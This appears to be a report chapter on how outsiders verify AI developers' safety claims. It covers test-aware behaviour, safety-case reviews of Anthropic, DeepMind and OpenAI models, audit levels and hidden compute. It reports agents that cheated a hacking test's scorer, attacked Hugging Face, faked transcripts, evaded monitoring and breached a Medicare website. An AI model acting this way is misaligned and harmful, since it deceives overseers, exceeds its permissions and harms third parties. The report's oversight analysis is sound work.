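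In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of episodes where it did not. Overall, though, the study found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then poured the liquid it had been told to pour.

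If recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, it can reverse a conclusion about safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, under a rule that allows 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use. Repeating the test would only make the 5% estimate more precise. To find the gap, the verifier has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in conditions like ordinary use.

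### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the laboratory procedure and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. A regulator that repeated the laboratory test would have confirmed the company's results.

Researchers at West Virginia University instead put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson and colleagues reported that two Volkswagens that had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory exceeded it on the road, one emitting 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

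Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. After regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to defeat the tests. The regulators didn't have to figure out how the software worked, because the burden was on the company to explain the road measurements before it could sell the new cars.

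An AI verifier could make a similar measurement by buying access to a model as an ordinary customer, or by asking the developer for a random sample of real conversations. For a model that is not yet on sale, OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations with an older model, deleting its last reply and having the new model write a replacement, so that the rest of the conversation is real. But Li and colleagues found that transcripts kept traces of the model that wrote them even after the last nine messages were replaced, so the new model might detect that the earlier replies were not its own.

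A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, so a few weeks of driving were enough to expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Samples of real use could similarly show how often a model cheats on programming tasks or misleads its users. But they would provide little evidence about whether it could help someone build a weapon, because hardly any customers ask for that. The verifier still needs purpose-built tests for such abilities, and a model may recognise them as tests.

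## Reviewing a developer's safety case

A regulator needs to know whether releasing a model is acceptably safe. Tests alone can't establish this, because they only show what the model did under certain conditions. In a safety case, the developer argues that release is acceptably safe, based on the tests, the safeguards and how people will use the model. A reviewer then decides whether the argument is sound.

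### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe when our staff use it to write software". The claim's scope specifies the model version, the tools the model can use, who will use it and how long the claim will hold, so a case for supervised use by staff would not cover selling the same model to the public.

The developer then has to connect its evidence to the claim. It might argue that the model would have to work for many hours without a mistake to sabotage the company's software, that it usually makes a mistake within an hour, and that the company's monitoring would catch that mistake. Each of these smaller claims needs its own evidence, such as test results or monitoring logs. Researchers at Anthropic expect a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

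*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories. The developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model, or that the model would not try. If models become much more powerful, the developer could also rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Arguments from inability are probably the easiest to test, but they stop being true as models improve.

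A reviewer works through the argument looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. If the developer claims that the model fails within an hour, a log of it working for three hours without a mistake would contradict the claim. Learning that the testers had given the model poor tools would not contradict the claim, but would leave it without much support.

Small doubts add up in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on ten steps and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 60% sure that all ten hold, assuming the doubts are independent. A reviewer can therefore find every step persuasive and still not accept the conclusion.

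The reviewer also has to look for dangers that the argument never mentions. One way is to list the risk pathways, the routes by which the system could cause harm, before reading the developer's list. A reviewer who reads the developer's list first is more likely to miss what the developer missed. Any pathway that appears only on the reviewer's list is a possible gap in the argument.

### Reactors, oil platforms and the Nimrod

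British regulators have relied on safety cases for decades. In nuclear power, a site's operator writes the case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation examine the parts where a mistake would matter most. The operator can therefore partly predict what they will read. Even with this selective review, regulators took about five years, from 2007 to 2012, to assess the reactor design for the Hinkley Point C power station.

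The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that such inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that operators identify their own hazards and explain how they control them. An operator now may not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its safety case.

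A safety case can also hide a danger. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel reached a very hot pipe after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The year before, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod in which they missed how dangerous this pipe was.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and deliberately didn't tell the ministry how many. The ministry's staff then classed the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, approved BAE Systems' work without reading the company's reports.

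Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the equipment help write them. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, made a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, so that they would look for failures a safety case can overlook. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

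An outside reviewer can supply some of the hostility Leveson wanted. But QinetiQ's approval shows that hiring one achieves nothing if they don't do the work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses an argument much like a safety case. Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that they might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

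- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, sample data from its tests for misaligned behaviour, and an internal team's critique of the draft. METR also reviewed the redactions Anthropic planned for the public version, found them reasonable, and confirmed that the public text marked each one.

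METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. For example, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that METR's access was good enough to bring out the best performance Anthropic had seen. Anthropic had to explain each answer briefly, and METR was not allowed to publish the answers.

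Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, which METR could not have discovered from the draft. The finding mattered because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on being able to read the model's reasoning. Anthropic revised parts of its report.

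METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what the company's staff believed. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees in private. METR interviewed only one employee before publication, who had not seen the company's answers, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR had to trust Anthropic on many of the facts. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models, and it relied on Anthropic's statement that the company had received no internal reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

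An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. More changed than these totals show, because some issues in the final version were new and Anthropic had also fixed problems that METR raised in conversation. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and it found no issues serious enough to affect that conclusion.

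Two of the remaining significant issues were that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad goals, or to recognise a test, without reasoning about it in writing. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Among the minor issues, Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought this was barely evidence at all.

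METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its confidence came partly from Opus 4's limited abilities and from experience with earlier models, so the same argument would be weaker for a more capable model.

### Claude Opus 4.6

That more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, arrived in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that it posed a very low but not negligible risk, but criticises the argument more heavily. METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It had seen misbehaviour that those tests missed, and it expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial.

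METR also objected to a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which was the main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not work dangerously well by itself. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But at first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended replacing the survey with tests that could set a firm upper limit on the model's abilities.

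Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some answers resolved METR's doubts while others raised new ones. METR learned that an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people check the unscanned tasks, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage, and said that the model was probably worse at sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

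Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from the review. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use the review of the original. The original report is better evidence of how well the developer argues without help, because a revised case may answer only the objections a reviewer happened to raise.

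Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to veto publication of METR's review. It did not, and METR reworded only one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

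METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about frequent problems, since people use the model heavily, but poor evidence about rare or delayed sabotage. By the rule of three, four weeks without a major incident is consistent with a true rate of up to about three every four weeks. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have this evidence. The Nimrod's much longer record, 30 years of flying, also misled people.

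### Automated research and METR's later work

Anthropic also argued that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support this claim.

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the argument for it inadequate. If Anthropic had carried a legal burden of proof, METR's verdict that the argument was inadequate should have counted against the company, whatever METR believed about the risk. But METR's review had no legal force, and Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February.

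METR later investigated the pace of research at Anthropic. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also estimated that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most affected METR's conclusions.

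In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that this estimate undermines Anthropic's judgment, published days later, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up research. METR's figure was for a different internal model with fairly similar abilities, so it does not strictly contradict Anthropic. But a reviewer with its own measurement can challenge a claim much more directly than one who can only criticise the developer's reasoning.

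Anthropic does not get an outside review of every report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that a trust that oversees the company could have requested one for the August 2026 Risk Report but had not. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* mentions that METR has since questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk is low.

### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

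Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers examined the case and reported on it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft of the paper near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

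DeepMind's argument began with the premise that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled people and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked one or the other.

With this structure, the developer needs to be right about only one of the two abilities. If a reviewer is 80% sure that the model lacks each ability, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96%, assuming independence. But both halves of the argument depend on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If the reviewer is only 70% sure of that premise, the argument supports the conclusion with a probability of about 67%. Better tests of the abilities could raise that to 70% at most.

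The reviewers focused on this premise. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause it. DeepMind said it supported this with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They found only a short paragraph in which DeepMind observed that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies.

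They also found counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary controls and reached a powerful system without any stealth.

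Knight Capital is a weaker example than it seems because its losses fell short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, while its case was about deliberate sabotage. But a model trying to cause such a failure might need to make only one change that looked like a mistake, so the CrowdStrike incident is still a reason to doubt the premise.

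The scope of DeepMind's case was also unclear. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. It also did not say what observation would invalidate the case, even though the case depended on the model lacking certain abilities and DeepMind's engineers were working to improve some of them.

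Barrett and colleagues judged the test results moderate evidence that Gemini performed poorly on those tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They tried to weigh the evidence with formal probability methods, but found the output too subjective to be directly useful. They also applied the standard they would expect for a release decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or published it only as research.

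### How access changed what reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues found an unsupported premise just by reading a published paper. METR could not have discovered Anthropic's doubtful answer about training that way, because only Anthropic's records contained the facts. Reviewers usually have to test safeguards to find their flaws. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

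| Review | Access | What the reviewers learned | What they could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 4 | Unredacted draft, checklist, one staff interview | Training may have affected the model's written reasoning | Computing estimates and most checklist answers |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted draft, answers to over two dozen questions | A scan had missed 4% of training tasks, and an experiment was flawed | Whether other experiments had similar flaws |
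| Barrett and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A published paper and brief contact | A central premise lacked evidence | Whether DeepMind had relevant analyses it hadn't published |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI | A pilot review of internal systems | Agents could have evaded monitoring | Whether OpenAI's fixes worked |

Reviewers with more access also accepted more restrictions. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, and its review of Opus 4.6 was subject to a veto, while Barrett and colleagues only gave DeepMind a chance to comment. A law could separate access from such restrictions by giving reviewers a right to the evidence and allowing the developer only to redact sensitive details.

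METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Writing the assessment lets a reviewer apply the same questions to several companies and avoid starting from a developer's own account of its risks. However, it moves much of the work back to the reviewer, and METR still needed the companies to take part.

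### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Anthropic and DeepMind wrote about models that already existed, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Earlier that month, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.

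OpenAI's proposed guidelines address the possibility that a model will cause harm while still in training, and cover how to train, contain and monitor it. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, store records of their agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and stop training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover how a model is used after training, whether inside the company or by the public.

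Several senior leaders, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Individual vetoes let one worried leader stop a run without persuading the others. But these reviewers all work for the developer, and a research leader could be responsible for a run and also help decide whether it continues. The reviewers could easily all assume that the run is safe, as the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was.

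OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

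On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. They can test unreleased models and examine training data. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

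Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

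Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies across the industry show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To pass the first level, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models.

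OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the levels. Without an enforcer, a company whose safety case was too weak would decide for itself whether to stop.

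### Whether finding a flaw is cheaper than writing the case

A reviewer has an advantage over the developer who writes a safety case, because the developer has to support every necessary step and the reviewer needs to refute only one. For example, Barrett and colleagues could cite the CrowdStrike failure in a sentence. METR asked a follow-up question that exposed the doubtful answer about training, and Anthropic did the investigation.

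But reviewers lose much of this advantage if they feel obliged to repair an incomplete case. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months constructing risk pathways and a system description that DeepMind had not supplied. They note that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A regulator that enforces the burden of proof can do this.

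Even four person-months per review may be too slow. The EU's 36-person enforcement unit could complete about 108 such reviews a year if it did nothing else. Five developers that each released a model every month, with separate safety cases for four kinds of risk, would submit 240 cases a year. Regulators could keep up by reviewing only the changes since the last model, but METR doubted that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be strong evidence about the newer one.

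A flaw in a safety case doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer can supply better evidence or narrow the claim, for example by replacing "all of Google" with "two research teams". Narrowing the claim improves the document, but it makes the model safer only if the developer also restricts the model's use to match.

A review that finds no serious flaw is strong evidence that a safety case is sound only if the reviewer was likely to find such a flaw. Suppose half of all safety cases contain a serious flaw and a reviewer would find it 60% of the time. When the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the case is flawed falls from 50% to 29%. If the reviewer would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%. Nobody has measured how often reviewers of AI safety cases find serious flaws that are present.

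A regulator could estimate how many flaws in a safety case reviewers have missed by using a method that software engineers use for bugs. Two teams review the same case separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if some flaws are easy for both teams to find and others are hard for both.

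The regulator could also plant errors in old safety cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Mistakes of reasoning, such as a test result that doesn't support the claim it is attached to, would be easy to plant, but a danger that nobody in the field has thought of would be much harder.

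## Finding what the developer left out or did not know

Consistency checks compare a developer's records with one another, so they test only what the developer has declared, and random spot checks have the same limit. A developer that trains a second model on chips it never listed can still hand over perfectly consistent records of the first.

A developer's evidence may leave something out because the developer is concealing it or doesn't know about it. If the developer is concealing it, somebody at the company knows about it, and the verifier may be able to learn it from staff or suppliers. Staff have nothing to reveal if the developer doesn't know. For example, in July 2026 an OpenAI manager could have honestly told a verifier that the company knew of no breach of government computers in Australia, although one of its agents had broken into a government website there in June.

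### Right about the model, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which auditors can be right about what they examined and still mislead people about the company.

Auditors may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. A leading developer has many models at once, including research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. About 95% of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

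A system can also change after the audit, even if its weights stay the same. The developer might relax a safety filter, give the model a new tool or rewrite its standing instructions. Or the auditors might test a trial version whose settings already differ from those of the public system.

Safe components can form an unsafe system. OpenAI ran the agents in separate test environments meant to isolate them from one another, but let them install software from a shared store, which METR understands was not designed to keep its users apart. The agents used the store to exchange messages, so an auditor who had checked only the barriers around each test environment would have wrongly concluded that the agents were isolated.

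A company may protect its public product well but leave its internal systems exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditors approved. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

### How much each audit level takes on trust

To avoid these errors, auditors have to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how its managers make decisions. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust. The last column shows when Brundage and colleagues thought, in January 2026, that each level would be feasible.

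| Level | Length | Access and methods | What auditors still take on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system from outside, with safety filters on or off; read some documents; interview key staff | Most of the company's statements, including those about training | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | See parts of the system's internals, samples of logs, and computing records; repeat some company tests; interview staff in several departments | That the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
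| 3, high | Several years | Examine any model, training data, process or decision; monitor systems continuously; account for computing use | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Use tamper-evident logs and several independent teams; inspect sites without warning; take apart sample chips | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

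Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. Auditors at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At level 2 they can also catch a company that reports only its best results, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

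Auditors can't detect an undisclosed training run at level 1 or 2. At level 3 they can detect large ones, if they can account for enough of the company's computing. But Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for leading AI in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, because the higher levels aren't ready. Auditors working at the recommended levels will therefore learn much more about the systems a company declares than about whether it has others.

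Level 4 is meant to give "treaty-grade" confirmation. The audit teams would share no tools or suppliers, so that one compromised product couldn't give them all false results. They would also offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing.

### Records the developer does not control

A verifier looking for hidden systems can begin with the companies that supplied the hardware. Shavit proposes that the countries that produce AI chips track each one through the supply chain, so that a developer can't buy 120,000 chips and declare only 100,000. An inspector could add up the developer's purchases, subtract the chips it could prove it had sold or scrapped, and ask to see the rest.

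This would require the cooperation of the chip-producing countries, and it would work poorly for chips sold before tracking began. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warns that governments might be unable to find some of them. A developer could also train on consumer chips, though less efficiently. Because of these untracked chips, a verifier could not reliably detect secret training runs below a certain size.

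If a developer rents its chips, it may own none that an inspector could count. Its cloud company's bills could reveal computing that it didn't declare, but the verifier needs a legal right to get them directly from the cloud company. Otherwise the developer could fool the verifier, as Wirecard fooled its auditor. The bills would show how many chips the developer rented and for how long, but usually not what it used them for.

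Electricity records are cheap to collect and could reveal an undeclared data centre, but not a small secret run inside a declared one. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 314 chips in Shavit's example of a hidden run would draw about 0.4 megawatts, while all 100,000 of the developer's chips would draw 140 megawatts. A run 50 times as large would draw about 22 megawatts, but if the developer claimed that the chips involved were answering customers' questions, a verifier couldn't disprove it from the electricity records alone.

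Interviews with staff can contradict a developer's claims about its decisions, such as that managers followed the company's release procedure. Interviews require only some of the verifier's time, but employees may be less candid if their employer can find out what they said.

Employees can also come forward on their own. Suppose 50 of them know about a hidden training run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If only ten people know, the chance is 18%. If fear of dismissal halved each person's chance of reporting, the 64% would fall to 39%.

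Rival developers have the expertise to recognise a doubtful claim, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's systems. Such tests could contradict a developer's claim about how its model behaves. But a rival has a commercial interest in finding fault, and it usually can't see private systems. Giving it more access could expose trade secrets. AI companies already worry that outside evaluators will pass information to competitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

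Incident reports from victims can contradict a developer's claim that its agents stayed where they were supposed to. This evidence takes almost no work from the verifier, but it exists only if the victim notices the intrusion and can trace it to the developer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

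Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him saying "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing company secrets. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the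 dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors.

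Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief outside evaluators could break a confidentiality policy while doing it. Outsiders can't judge how likely that is, because OpenAI did not publish its findings. But OpenAI did not end its relationship with METR, which was one of the four organisations it signed agreements with in November.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover employees who warn the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about catastrophic risk, but not those who warn a private evaluator such as METR. Evaluators could protect the staff they talk to by agreeing in writing with the developer beforehand on what those staff may disclose.

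### The Medicare breach

The Australian breach began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get private data from one government health agency. It then broke into a website for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

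OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The team started looking for such incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI therefore already had the evidence it needed to discover the breach but had not examined it.

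A random spot check would almost certainly have missed the breach too if only a few of those billions of runs recorded it. Searching all the runs for unexpected connections to government websites would have been much better, but the verifier would have needed to think of that search and have access to all the logs.

OpenAI waited another 29 days before it told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the website was vulnerable. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information.

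OpenAI also had gaps in its live monitoring. In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood estimated that about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents using OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. This system could not have supported a claim that none of OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, because at least 6% of the traffic was outside it.

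### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

METR also investigated the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this left gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. The larger set changed METR's understanding. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name.

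METR then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It estimated from the results that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. Financial auditors look for unrecorded sales in much the same way. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this test would not have detected the omission if the company had deleted the same agents from both.

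METR established from this evidence that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had test tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

METR was less sure that all the records were authentic. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. It also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the software store before OpenAI copied the messages.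 A developer can therefore hand over records without knowing that its own AI has altered them.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5% of the attacking agents had used the same model. One of METR's agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it often adopted the rogue agents' reasoning.

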